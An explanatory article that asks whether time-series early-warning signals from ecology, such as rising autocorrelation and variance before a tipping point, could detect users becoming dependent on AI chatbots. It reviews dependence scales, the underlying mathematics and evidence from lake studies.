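# Early-warning signals and dependence on AI assistants: can time-series statistics flag a user before the shift?

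## What are early-warning signals, and what does it mean to depend on an AI assistant?

An early-warning signal is a statistic, computed from repeated measurements of a system, that tends to rise before certain abrupt changes in that system. Ecologists have looked for such signals in lakes and forests, climate scientists in ocean currents, and psychologists in people at risk of depression. The method appeals partly because it needs no detailed model of what is going wrong, and in principle a long record of ordinary ups and downs is enough. AI assistants are conversational programs, such as ChatGPT, that people use for work, school and company. They leave that kind of record for every user, and some users come to feel that they cannot do without them. Could the same statistics identify people who are drifting toward dependence before they become dependent?

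### A lake that turns

The usual teaching example is a shallow lake. While the water is clear, sunlight reaches the bottom and plants grow there. The plants help keep the water clear because their roots hold the mud down and they shelter the tiny animals that eat algae. If a storm stirs up the mud, the water clears again after some days. The clear state is an attractor, meaning a state that a system returns to after small disturbances.

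If the farms around the lake leak a little more phosphorus, a nutrient in fertilizer, every year, the lake looks much the same for a long time, perhaps slightly greener. Then the algae shade out so many plants that the rest cannot hold the mud, the murkier water kills more plants, and the lake turns turbid. Phosphorus is the control parameter, a slowly changing condition that determines how stable the present state is. The phosphorus level at which the clear state disappears is a tipping point, and the large, abrupt and lasting change that follows is a regime shift.

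Turbid water is also an attractor, because the plants do not grow back without light and the mud does not settle without plants. Phosphorus therefore has to fall well below the tipping point before the clear state returns, a lag known as hysteresis. Many systems have no second attractor or tipping point. They get worse smoothly as the pressure on them grows, though they can still end up in a bad state.

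A lake recovers more slowly from disturbances as it nears its tipping point. While phosphorus is below the tipping point, the lake has a resting level of murkiness, which is its clear state, and a higher threshold level. If a storm pushes murkiness past the threshold, plants die and the lake keeps getting cloudier on its own; if murkiness stays below the threshold, the lake clears again. Clearing and clouding balance at both levels, so the net push on the water is zero there, and between them it is toward the clear state. As phosphorus rises, the two levels move closer together until they meet at the tipping point. Because the push changes smoothly and is zero at both levels, it can't get very large when the gap between them is small, so the effects of a small storm that once faded in days now take weeks to fade.

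The speed of that return is the recovery rate, and its fall toward zero is called critical slowing down. This slowing changes a series of measurements in two ways. Autocorrelation rises, meaning that each day's murkiness resembles the previous day's more closely, because less of any disturbance fades overnight. Variance also rises, meaning that the swings get wider, because new disturbances arrive before old ones are gone. Neither change has to appear before a noise-induced shift, in which one exceptional storm pushes the lake over the threshold while the clear state is still stable.

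### Four things called dependence

The lake has one well-defined bad outcome. "Dependence on AI" has at least four, and researchers often use one word for all of them.

Problematic AI use is the closest to what most people mean by addiction. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, define it as use of conversational AI that someone struggles to control and that interferes with the rest of their life. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, retells a case that meets both parts of this definition. A 50-year-old man with a history of depression had ChatGPT play five virtual lovers, all modelled on an idol he admired. He spent around two hours a day with them, which is not a startling amount of screen time, but his use was problematic because his sleep and work suffered. In agreement with his psychiatrist, he replaced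 the lovers with two sisterly characters and ruled out love themes, and he gradually improved over the next ten days.

Other users find it harder to stop. Many of those in PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* found that willpower wasn't enough to resist the urge to return. In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) sorted Reddit posts about harm from AI and found that difficulty with self-regulation was the most common subject, at about 39% of posts. One of their two forums was r/ChatbotAddiction, so that share can't be taken as a rate among users in general.

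Emotional dependence means needing an AI system for comfort or company so much that its absence causes distress. It becomes visible when a company changes the product. Vasiliu reports that after the companion app Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users on a Reddit forum wrote of grief, anger and loss. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that some users grieve when an update changes a companion's personality. Grief doesn't quite prove dependence, since people also grieve for things they can live without. A Norwegian interview study of 25 Replika users, included in the systematic review *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, found that such disruptions led to grief and then to the end of the relationship.

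Overreliance concerns particular decisions: a person over-relies on an AI system by accepting its output without checking it when checking was warranted. In a survey reported in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026), one respondent had a chatbot do whole assignments, barely read the questions and simply used the answers. Overreliance has little to do with self-control, and a person can over-rely on an assistant they open once a month. Suh and colleagues likewise distinguish reliance, which concerns whether someone rightly accepts or rejects an output on a given task, from problematic use, which concerns whether they can regulate their engagement at all.

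Skill loss is a decline in what a person can do unaided after handing the task to AI. One programmer surveyed by Milton and colleagues noticed their coding skills beginning to atrophy as they spent less time writing code and more time reviewing it. This was the programmer's own impression rather than a test result, but Suh and colleagues also cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which immediate gains in performance could hide a gradual loss of expertise and independent judgment. The wider evidence is mixed. In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies and found converging signs that overreliance erodes skills, but the two studies of actual skills they list had contrasting results.

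Heavy use alone is not one of the four kinds of dependence. A translator might work with an assistant all day but check its drafts, still be able to do the job without it, and not miss it on holiday. That translator's control, comfort, judgment and skill are all intact. Suh and colleagues likewise say that heavy use of conversational AI may remain purposeful and controlled. According to *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (2026), similar amounts of use can go with casual enjoyment, occasional reassurance, or a central role in how someone manages their emotions. Time spent therefore cannot define dependence, but it is still a clue, because people who use ChatGPT longer tend to score higher on questionnaires about problematic use.

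### The questionnaires, and the quarrel over "addiction"

Nearly everything researchers know about dependence on AI comes from questionnaires. A typical one is the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which Yu, Chen and Yang published in 2024 after developing it on 1,040 Taiwanese adults. Respondents rate eleven statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), so totals run from 11 to 44. The statements describe experiences such as opening a chatbot without meaning to, losing sleep because of it, or hiding from family how much one uses it.

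Yu and colleagues took the structure from internet gaming disorder, a condition that the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, DSM-5-TR, lists as needing further study. The criteria, as Suh and colleagues set them out, are:

- preoccupation with the activity
- discomfort or distress when it is unavailable (withdrawal)
- needing more of it for the same satisfaction (tolerance)
- loss of control over the time spent
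- decline in social, work or school life
- loss of interest in things the person used to enjoy
- use of the activity to escape or relieve a low mood

Most people score near the bottom of the scale. In the original sample, the median was 13 and four fifths of respondents scored about 21 or lower, while someone who gave the second-lowest answer to every statement would score 22. Higher scores were correlated with depression and psychological distress, which is some evidence that the scale measures more than enthusiasm for the product.

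It may not capture an addiction, though. Dagnino and colleagues object that most of the scales take their criteria wholesale from behavioural addiction, and so tend to assume rather than test that problematic AI use has the structure of gambling or gaming. This seems right, since a questionnaire adapted from gaming can identify people who answer as troubled gamers do, but has no items for whatever might be peculiar to AI. One study in the review even took seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction. The labels are unreliable too. Of seven studies that framed the problem as overreliance, only two used questionnaires that measured it. Three measured compulsive use, and the other two used measures that were mixed or impossible to classify.

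Neither DSM-5-TR nor ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification, includes a diagnosis of AI addiction. According to Suh and colleagues, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) argue in *People are not becoming "AIholic"* that nobody should treat intensive ChatGPT use as a pathology without clear evidence of impaired control, distress, negative consequences and impaired functioning. In *Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?*, Yankouskaya, Liebherr and Ali (2025) argue that ChatGPT's design could lead people to use it more and more and let it crowd out other priorities, two familiar signs of addiction, because it answers immediately, adapts to users and validates their feelings.

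The two camps disagree more about terminology than about substance. Yankouskaya and colleagues say that by "addiction" they mean a tendency toward dependent behaviour, not a condition that meets formal criteria. They propose a mechanism and call for research on it. Their critics want evidence of harm in actual users, which a plausible mechanism does not provide.

*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, December 2, 2026) describes a review in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, in which a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo examined 12 original studies of robots and chatbots against strict definitions of attachment and addiction. In attachment theory, a person with a true bond wants to stay close to the figure, turns to it in distress, explores the world from it as a secure base, and suffers when separated from it. Addiction requires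 loss of control, the crowding out of other priorities, or persistence despite harm. The studies showed personally meaningful connections, but did not show either attachment in this sense or a distinct behavioural addiction.

A lack of proof does not establish absence, and the review covered only twelve studies, two of them preprints. The team also had to reconstruct its selection of studies because the original search logs had not survived. The review is therefore better evidence about the state of the research than about the state of users. Impram and colleagues do reach one conclusion relevant to early warning, describing involvement with AI as a wide spectrum rather than a single path from warm feelings to disorder. A spectrum across many people is compatible with sudden shifts within one person, but it gives no particular reason to expect them.

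Milton and colleagues found a different difficulty when they surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly, between June and August 2025. The 74 who agreed that they felt dependent disagreed, on average, with the items on existing dependence scales. Their median answer to a statement about being emotionally dependent on chatbots was the lowest possible, the same as everyone else's. They mostly took dependence to mean turning to the chatbot constantly, saving effort, and handing over their learning and decisions. Only five of them reported using chatbots for companionship.

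Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales need to change. But the young adults may have been using "dependent" loosely, as people do about their phones, in which case the scales were right not to count them. The survey cannot settle this. Scores on several items did rise with self-reported dependence, with correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.5, which hints that the scales capture some of what users mean by the word. Users who called themselves dependent tended to score higher on those items than the others, but mostly still on the "disagree" side. Anyone who wants to check whether a warning came true will first have to decide whether to define dependence by the scale or by the user's own report.

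In the same survey, users who felt dependent typically turned to chatbots several times a day, while the rest did so several times a week, a difference that an operator could see. More of the users who felt dependent also said that their use had increased a lot. Session length did not distinguish the two groups.

### The proposal

The idea is to compute from one user's log, the time-stamped record of their sessions and messages, whether recovery is slowing, and to warn before dependence sets in. The user's ordinary pattern of use is like the clear lake, and a deadline or a bad week is like the storm. Their use jumps, then settles back. If it takes longer and longer to settle, or if autocorrelation and variance climb month after month, the system raises an alarm while the old pattern still holds.

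Problematic use and emotional dependence are the natural targets, since session times contain little information about whether someone checked an answer or could have written it themselves. Nobody appears to have tried the method on chatbot logs. If it worked, it would flag a light user who takes longer after each successive bad week to stop having late-night conversations, whom a cap on hours would miss. Unlike a cap, it would also avoid flagging a translator who is online all day but returns to normal use after every rush.

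## How can a time series show that a system is close to a tipping point?

The most direct way to measure a recovery rate is to disturb a system slightly and time its return. Ecologists have done this in laboratory tanks, but it is impractical for a large lake and objectionable for a person. It is seldom necessary, because small disturbances hit almost every real system all the time, as Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) pointed out in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, a review on which much of the later work builds. The recovery rate therefore affects ordinary time-series data, and a little algebra shows how.

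### From recovery rate to autocorrelation and variance

Take one measured quantity, say the minutes a person spends with a chatbot each day, and let y be its distance from that person's usual level. Random shocks push y up or down, while a pull brings it back toward zero at a speed proportional to its size:

dy/dt = −λy + shocks

The recovery rate λ sets the strength of the pull. The shocks have size σ, which means they would add σ² to the variance of y every day if nothing pulled y back.

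Without new shocks, a deviation shrinks to a fraction exp(−λΔt) of itself after a time Δt. Suppose a bad evening puts someone 60 minutes above their usual level. A day later they are still 22 minutes above it if λ is 1 per day, 49 minutes if λ is 0.2, and 57 minutes if λ is 0.05. New shocks arrive during that day too, but they have nothing to do with the old deviation, so they scatter the points around the line that links one day to the next without changing its slope. As long as y has the same spread on both days, that slope is also the correlation between them. The autocorrelation is therefore:

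φ = exp(−λΔt)

The variance V follows from a balance between gains and losses. In a very short time dt the shocks add σ²dt to it. The pull meanwhile multiplies every deviation by 1 − λdt, which reduces the variance by about 2λV dt. The spread stops changing when the two amounts are equal, so that:

V = σ²/(2λ)

Both statistics rise as λ falls. For daily measurements the numbers are:

| Recovery rate λ (per day) | Time for half a disturbance to fade | Autocorrelation φ | Variance V |
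|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 days | 0.37 | 0.5σ² |
| 0.2 | 3.5 days | 0.82 | 2.5σ² |
| 0.05 | 14 days | 0.95 | 10σ² |

Autocorrelation cannot exceed 1, so it has little room to rise near the tipping point. Between the last two rows it rises by only 0.13, while the variance quadruples. Scheffer and colleagues show a similar pattern in a simulated population under harvesting. The correlation between successive states was 0.76 far from the tipping point and 0.90 close to it. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) rose from 0.016 to 0.091.

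Variance has a different weakness, in that it depends on σ, the size of the shocks. If someone's life becomes more eventful and the shocks grow by 40%, the variance roughly doubles even though λ has not changed. Autocorrelation does not depend on the size of the shocks, so a rise in both statistics is better evidence of slowing than a rise in variance alone.

### Why the recovery rate reaches zero

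In the lake, recovery slows because the attractor and the threshold move closer together. The simplest model with a tipping point, which mathematicians call a fold or saddle-node bifurcation, shows by how much:

dx/dt = μ − x²

Here x is the state, such as the clarity of a lake, and μ is the control parameter, defined so that it falls to zero at the tipping point. The state stops changing where the right-hand side is zero, at x = √μ and x = −√μ. A state slightly above √μ falls and one slightly below it rises, so √μ is the attractor. The threshold is −√μ, because a state below it keeps falling.

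To find the recovery rate, put the system a small distance y from the attractor, so that x = √μ + y. The equation becomes:

dy/dt = −2√μ·y − y²

When y is small, y² is negligible, leaving only the pull from the previous model, with λ = 2√μ. This recovery rate equals the distance between the attractor and the threshold, so both shrink to zero as μ does. Once μ is negative, x has no equilibrium. Scheffer and colleagues find that the recovery rate is also proportional to this distance in a slightly different model, and report that in more realistic models it still falls steadily as the threshold gets closer.

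Because λ depends on the square root of μ, it falls fastest just before the tipping point. Suppose μ starts at 0.25, where λ is 1 per day, and falls steadily to zero over 400 days. After 300 days λ has only halved, autocorrelation has risen from 0.37 to 0.61, and variance has doubled. λ doesn't reach 0.2 until day 384, or 0.05 until day 399. In this example, the system can't reach the spread in the last row of the table, because by then it needs two weeks to undo half a disturbance and has only one day left. A chance shock may well have tipped it before then. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026) analyse the same fold in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* and call this a "race against the clock", since the expected wait for a chance shift shortens as the tipping point nears.

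The trend might also give a date for the tipping point. In this model λ² equals 4μ, so λ² falls in a straight line whenever μ does. In the 400-day example, λ² is 1 at the start, 0.5 on day 200 and 0.25 on day 300, and a straight line through those points reaches zero on day 400. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) test forecasts of this kind in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*. They rearrange the autocorrelation formula to get λ = −ln(φ)/Δt, then extend the line a fixed time into the future.

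Ashwin and colleagues argue that forecasting a tipping point requires slow change in the conditions, small shocks, a reliable estimate of λ, and a trend that will continue. The last requirement is the hardest to check. A line can fit a long record well and still mislead if the conditions later reverse, as they would for a chatbot user whose stressful year ends. They also simulated pairs of systems in which a shift in the slower system pushes the faster one toward its own tipping point. Warning signs for the faster system may then appear only while the slower one is already shifting.

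### The standard procedure

Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) turned the theory into a practical procedure in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*. They demonstrated it on a simulated plant population, which they knew had a tipping point. Over 1,000 time steps they raised the grazing rate from 1 to just past the fold at about 2.6, and the population collapsed around step 970.

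Dakos and colleagues kept only the data from before the collapse, evenly spaced in time. They removed the trend because a slow decline makes neighbouring values resemble each other even when recovery has not slowed. To do this, they smoothed the series with a running average that gives nearby points the most weight, then subtracted the smooth curve and analysed what was left. Choosing the width of the smoothing takes judgement. If it is too narrow, the curve follows the fluctuations and the subtraction removes the signal. Regular cycles also have to be removed, and a record of chatbot use would probably have a weekly one.

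The next step was to calculate autocorrelation and standard deviation within a moving window, which in their analysis covered half the series, or 485 points. They moved the window forward one point at a time and recalculated both, producing a new series for each statistic. In *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) explain that short windows give noisy estimates, while long ones blur the change researchers are trying to detect. They suggest at least 30 to 50 observations per window.

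Kendall's tau, the usual measure of trend, is the share of all pairs of windows in which the later value is higher, minus the share in which it is lower. It ranges from −1 for a statistic that always falls to 1 for one that always rises. Autocorrelation in the detrended plant series had a tau of 0.944, so the later window had the higher value in about 97% of pairs.

Neighbouring windows share all but one of their points, so the statistic drifts smoothly, and a smooth drift can easily look like a trend. To find out how easily, Dakos and colleagues fitted a linear model with no tipping point to the detrended data and used it to generate 1,000 artificial series with a similar correlation structure. They calculated tau for each one and compared the results with the original series' tau.

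Autocorrelation clearly passed this test. A trend this strong arose by chance in at most 0.1% of the artificial series, and the result held across many choices of window and smoothing. For the standard deviation, the figure was 7.3%, above the conventional 5% cut-off. The series tested was built to tip and had 970 evenly spaced points and a known cause, so a weaker result on real data would not be surprising. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) likewise reports that common indicators can have severe error rates even under favourable assumptions.

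The artificial series also have shocks of constant size, while shocks in real series may vary in size. In *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, Masuda (2026) simulated a system with growing fluctuations but no tipping point. Its variance had an average tau of 0.873, higher than the 0.777 for a system that was approaching a fold.

Masuda's remedy is to check the shape of the rise in variance. Putting λ = 2√μ into the variance formula gives V = σ²/(4√μ), which rises slowly at first and then ever more steeply as μ approaches zero. Masuda's method, TIPMOC, fits both a curve of this type and a straight line to the variance, and raises an alarm only if the curve fits clearly better three times in a row. It raised an alarm in all 100 runs that approached the fold and in none of the 100 runs with growing fluctuations. The second set was an easier test than it looks,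 because Masuda made the variance in those runs grow in a straight line, which is the alternative that TIPMOC tests for. A harmless rise that accelerated would be a harder test. Masuda has also not yet applied the method to real data. The simulations used 100 measurements at each of up to 50 values of the control parameter, and collecting 5,000 measurements from one person at one a day would take more than 13 years.

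### Alternatives to the moving window

The moving-window method assumes that λ is constant within each window, even though its purpose is to detect changes in λ across windows. Time-varying autoregressive models, the main alternative, don't need this assumption. An autoregressive model predicts each value from earlier ones. The simplest version multiplies the last value by a coefficient, which corresponds to φ, and adds a constant and a random shock. In the time-varying version, the coefficient can change slightly at every step, and an algorithm called a Kalman filter updates the estimate with each new measurement. The analyst then tests whether this model fits significantly better than one with a fixed coefficient.

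On the plant series, the estimated memory rose toward the collapse, with a tau of 0.736. The approach works with missing measurements and can separate measurement error from real fluctuations, both of which would help with a person's untidy record. But the result can depend on how many previous values the model uses. When Dakos and colleagues predicted each value from the previous three instead of the previous one, tau dropped to 0.164, although the two models fitted the data about equally well.

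Other indicators measure features of the series that autocorrelation and variance leave out. One is skewness, which measures how lopsided the fluctuations are. In the fold model, the y² term weakens the pull back to equilibrium on the side facing the threshold, so the system stays there longer and its fluctuations develop a longer tail in that direction. This effect can be hard to see, and the trend in skewness in the plant series was well within what chance would produce.

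Flickering occurs when large shocks push a system back and forth between two attractors before it finally stays in the new one. A chatbot user who had a few compulsive days, then a normal fortnight, then a compulsive week might be flickering. Dakos and colleagues also simulated flickering in a population. The standard deviation rose for about 8,000 of the 10,000 steps, then fell because the population was by then collapsed most of the time. Someone who waited for the variance to peak would have been late. Flickering is itself a late warning, since the system has already spent time in the new state.

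A harder problem is that the measured quantity may be the wrong one. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen consider a measurement that mixes the direction in which a system is losing stability with one that remains stable. Suppose the stable direction adds a constant variance of 10σ² to the worked example above. When λ falls from 1 to 0.2, the variance from the direction losing stability rises fivefold, but the total rises only 19%, from 10.5σ² to 12.5σ². The signal emerges only very close to the tipping point. They conclude that a flat record does not rule out an approaching shift.

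*Examining the research methods of early warning signals in clinical psychology* (Cui, Olthof and colleagues, 2025) extends the derivation to a person whose mood, sleep and other variables all influence one another. A depressed or healthy state may lose stability in only one direction, such as along mood, and a variable that doesn't lie along that direction may show little sign of it. Multivariate indicators are meant to get around this problem by following several variables together, for example by tracking whichever combination fluctuates most.

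Their derivation also assumes that the system starts from a single resting point. In people whose mood cycles rapidly between extremes, variance measures the size of the cycle and is a poor guide to its stability. The same would be true of someone who normally ignores a chatbot all week and binges on Saturdays. *Anticipating Critical Transitions in Psychological Systems Using Early Warning Signals* (2023) also found in simulations that whether the signals appeared depended strongly on the details of the system, despite their reputation for being generic.

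### Which shifts should give warning?

The cases above all involve an attractor that slowly disappears, but a system can also tip while its attractor is intact. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) sorts abrupt shifts by cause into bifurcation-induced, noise-induced and rate-induced tipping.

The lake with rising phosphorus is an example of bifurcation-induced tipping. In theory, a warning should appear before the lake tips if the phosphorus rises slowly enough and somebody is measuring a suitable quantity. Scheffer and colleagues note that milder slowing can also occur near non-catastrophic thresholds, where a system changes quickly but has no second attractor.

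In noise-induced tipping, an unusually large shock pushes the system into a different state, and λ need not have changed beforehand. If someone's chatbot use had been steady for a year and became compulsive within days of a bereavement, the year's record might contain no warning of the change.

In real systems, slow change can make an attractor's basin shallower until a shock pushes the system out of it. According to Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, the expected wait for a noise-induced shift depends exponentially on the basin's depth relative to the shocks. In the fold model that depth is proportional to λ³, so halving the recovery rate λ makes the basin eight times shallower, and a shift that was very unlikely can become likely well before the tipping point. The signals may rise beforehand, but the shift comes earlier than one would predict by extrapolating λ.

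Rate-induced tipping happens when conditions change too fast for the system to keep up. In the fold model, this can happen when the attractor and the threshold both move upward at a steady speed while μ stays fixed. The system is pushed upward at a rate of μ − x², where x is its position relative to the moving attractor and threshold, so it can never climb faster than μ. If they move faster than that, the system falls further behind until the threshold overtakes it. Yet if conditions were frozen at any moment, the attractor would still be there, with an unchanged recovery rate of 2√μ. The pull on a lagging system does weaken, so a gradual acceleration could leave some trace in the record. A sudden acceleration would not, and neither would an abrupt, permanent change in conditions, such as an app update that turns a homework helper into a companion overnight.

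*Koopman Early Warning Signals for Bifurcation and Rate-Induced Tipping* (Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this case. In its simulations of rate-induced tipping, autocorrelation and variance rose both in runs that tipped and in runs that did not, so neither signal distinguished the two. The new method fits a model to the system together with the changing condition that drives it, then tracks the size of the model's errors. The errors grew much more in the runs that tipped, including in a simplified model of Atlantic Ocean circulation. The method needs a record of the driving condition as well as of the system. For a chatbot user, that would mean knowing what was changing in the product or in the person's life, and a log of sessions and messages may contain little information about either.

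## How well have the signals predicted shifts in lakes and other ecosystems?

The signals have worked best in lakes that ecologists disturbed on purpose, and much worse in long monitoring records that scientists later searched for warnings.

### Lakes pushed on purpose

*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment to change the food web of Peter Lake, where small plankton-eating fish dominated. The lake held only 39 adult largemouth bass, which prey on those fish. The team added 12 more in July 2008 and another 30 in the summer of 2009. The bass bred, and by late August 2009 the lake had almost 1,300 young bass. The small fish bunched together, as fish do near predators, and their numbers fell. Larger water fleas became more common, and the amount of algae began to fluctuate. By mid-August 2010 the lake resembled a nearby one that bass had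 dominated throughout.

Every day in summer the team measured chlorophyll, a pigment that indicates how much algae is in the water, and calculated the indicators over the previous 28 days. In July 2009 the recovery rate fell close to zero and autocorrelation rose close to 1, and both happened again in early summer 2010. Variance was high for most of 2009 and early 2010. The first clear warning came about 13 months before the food web had finished changing.

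The warning came after the food web had started changing. The first bass had been added a year earlier, and Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the signals appeared while the transition was underway. A warning partway through is still useful if somebody can stop the change then, but they did not test whether anyone could.

The nearby lake, which the team left alone, made the result much more convincing. It had the same weather and the team sampled it the same way, so a hot summer that stirred up the algae should have shown up in both lakes. The algae in Peter Lake weren't naturally more erratic either, since chlorophyll had varied slightly less there than in the untouched lake in the three years before the experiment.

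A later experiment tested whether a warning leaves time to act. *Scientists develop method to warn of toxic algae blooms before they develop* (2016) reports that a team led by Michael Pace of the University of Virginia fed nutrients to lakes to provoke algal blooms. The warning came more than two weeks before the bloom. Where the team responded by cutting off the nutrients, the bloom reversed, while a lake that kept receiving them developed a large bloom. This is the best evidence that the signals can be useful in practice. But cutting off nutrients is a sensible treatment for algae whatever prompts it, and the comparison doesn't show that autocorrelation or variance gave a better warning than the amount of algae alone would have. Pace said it would be better to reduce the nutrients from the start.

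Signals can also appear across space. In *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation* (2017), Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues compared different places in one lake and found the expected changes in variance and in the correlation between places before an induced bloom. They found no such changes in a lake without added nutrients.

### Lakes and seas that shifted on their own

The best-known natural example is Lake Erhai in China. In 2012 Wang and colleagues reported that the diatoms (algae with glassy shells) preserved in its sediment had changed abruptly around 2001, as the lake became rich in nutrients. They concluded that the lake had flickered between two states for 10 to 30 years before that change. *Flickering as an early warning signal* argues that the usual signs of slowing down should fail where disturbances are strong, which makes flickering a plausible alternative.

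Carstensen, Telford and Birks (2013), in *Diatom flickering prior to regime shift*, suggested that the pattern in Lake Erhai came more from the data processing than from the diatoms. Wang and colleagues published a reply. Sediment is hard to analyse with this method because equal depths of mud rarely represent equal lengths of time. Analysts often have to fill in values between the measured ones, and these resemble their neighbours because they are calculated from them. The evidence that the lake changed is much stronger than the evidence that a warning signal came first.

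Measuring how often the signals work requires data from more than one lake. For *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems*, Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues (2016) therefore took 16 time series, mostly of plankton, from five well-studied lakes with known abrupt shifts. They calculated four indicators for each series (autocorrelation, standard deviation, skewness and the ratio of slow to fast fluctuations), which gave 64 results.

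The indicator moved in the expected direction before the shift in 36 of the 64 cases, or 56%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. At least one indicator moved as expected in 14 of the 16 series, which is no better than chance. Autocorrelation and the slow-to-fast ratio agreed in every series, so each series had only three separate chances of success, and three coin tosses produce at least one head in 14 of 16 attempts on average. Autocorrelation and standard deviation rose together in only five series. When Gsell and colleagues compared the trends with those in artificial series, only three of the 64 were significant in more than half of the comparisons.

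Some of the trends appeared years before the shift, and a few may have been real warnings, but a lake manager could not have told which. Gsell and colleagues also had no records from similar lakes that had stayed stable, so they could not observe how often the same trends appear when no shift follows.

Results from the Baltic Sea were equally mixed. Lindegren, Dakos and colleagues (2012), in *Early Detection of Ecosystem Regime Shifts*, studied two kinds of copepod, tiny crustaceans whose numbers changed drastically when the ecosystem shifted in the late 1980s. Variance rose beforehand but stayed within its historical range. Autocorrelation fell significantly, the opposite of what the theory predicts. But the data had one spring average per year, so a ten-year window held ten values, far fewer than the 30 to 50 that Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes suggest.

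### The 13% figure

The 13% figure in Burthe, Henrys and colleagues (2016), *Do early warning indicators consistently predict non-linear change in long-term ecological data?*, is not the share of transitions that the signals preceded, although critics often quote it that way.

Burthe and colleagues analysed 126 records of the abundance of plankton, fish and birds in British lakes and the North Sea. The records averaged 39 years. They tried to predict turning points, when a smoothed population trend switched between rising, falling and holding steady, such as a seabird colony levelling off after a period of growth. They treated a significant change in the trend of autocorrelation or variance as an alarm, and counted it as correct if a turning point followed within ten years.

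| Outcome | Autocorrelation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Turning point after an alarm | 19 | 16 |
| Turning point without an alarm | 61 | 64 |
| Alarm without a turning point | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 152 | 170 |

The 13% is 19 out of 152, a total that combines the 80 turning points with 72 false alarms. Sensitivity and positive predictive value are more informative. Autocorrelation gave an alarm before 19 of the 80 turning points, a sensitivity of 24%. Of its 91 alarms, 19 came before a turning point, a positive predictive value of 21%. For variance, sensitivity was 20% and positive predictive value was 15%.

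These results are still poor, especially since an alarm counted as correct if a turning point followed within ten years. Burthe and colleagues also tested whether alarms and turning points were linked in time more consistently than expected by chance. They found a significant link in only two of the 35 records that had turning points, about as many as chance alone might produce.

The test included changes that the theory may not cover. A population can level off without any attractor losing stability, and only one of the ecosystems, the North Sea, had a documented regime shift. Burthe and colleagues also counted an alarm whenever an indicator started or stopped rising, and in more than half of the changes they found in autocorrelation, it had stopped rising. The study is therefore weak evidence about true tipping points. It is better evidence of what happens when someone runs these statistics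 on whatever records are available to predict any important change, which is roughly what a chatbot company would be doing.

### Nine lakes, four critical transitions

O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, first worked out which shifts the signals should be able to predict. They took long plankton records from nine lakes around the world and treated each lake's phytoplankton (algae) and zooplankton (tiny animals) separately, which made 18 cases. They counted a case as a critical transition only if it showed an abrupt break over time, a matching break when plotted against environmental conditions, and values clustered around two levels with signs of hysteresis.

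Only four of the 18 qualified as critical transitions: the phytoplankton of Lake Kinneret and Lake Washington, and the zooplankton of Lake Kasumigaura and Lake Monona. Lake Washington's zooplankton also changed abruptly but lacked the other marks of a critical transition. O'Brien and colleagues call these classifications a best guess, because observation alone cannot fully distinguish a tipping point from a steep but reversible response.

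They then split the plankton into finer groups, which gave 44 time series that belonged to a critical transition and 242 that did not. They tested whether each method could tell the two kinds apart. Random guessing would score 50%.

- Methods that combined several series and checked a growing record against a threshold had an estimated success rate of 59% on monthly data and 71% on yearly data.
- The same growing-record approach, applied to one series at a time, reached 57% and 67%.
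- The traditional moving window, applied to one series at a time, was near chance on monthly data and reached only 29% on yearly data.
- EWSNet, a machine-learning model trained to recognise approaching transitions, reached about 41% on both.

Even the two better methods had uncertainty ranges that included 50%. Combining several series helped slightly, but no individual indicator was reliable both when a transition was coming and when none was.

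Even these scores were calculated in a way that favored the methods. O'Brien and colleagues tried different combinations of ways to remove trends and seasonal patterns from the data, and for each method kept the combination that gave the most correct predictions in the lakes with transitions. On monthly data, the five methods ended up with four different combinations. Someone monitoring a lake in real time couldn't choose this way, because it requires knowing which lakes later shifted.

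Data processing affected EWSNet more than the other methods. In one version, it detected 92% of the monthly series with a transition but correctly cleared only 20% of those without one. Across 44 series with a transition and 242 without, it would raise about 234 alarms, of which some 40 would be correct. That is 17%, barely above the 15% expected from picking series at random. When the training data were rescaled, EWSNet detected only 12% of the transitions but correctly cleared 77% of the other series.

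EWSNet's developers recommend adjusting it to the system being studied, but O'Brien and colleagues left it unadjusted to test whether it worked in general. A tailored version might do better. However, tailoring requires realistic examples of how the system behaves before it tips, and an ecologist who could supply them would already understand the system fairly well.

The signals may work somewhat better than the study suggests. It compared signals from individual groups of plankton with what happened to all the phytoplankton or zooplankton in the lake, and some groups may never slow down even when the whole community is losing stability. Someone who knew which groups to watch might get better results.

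### Why the experiments did better

Carpenter and colleagues knew what was pushing Peter Lake toward a shift because they were adding the bass themselves. They added them slowly compared with the speed at which plankton respond, as the theory requires, and a model of the lake had already predicted how the indicators should change. In natural records, several pressures change at once. O'Brien and colleagues had to represent them with a single combination of water temperature, nitrate and phosphorus, which may have missed the actual cause of a shift. Gsell and colleagues concluded that researchers need to understand the mechanism in advance even to choose the right quantity to measure.

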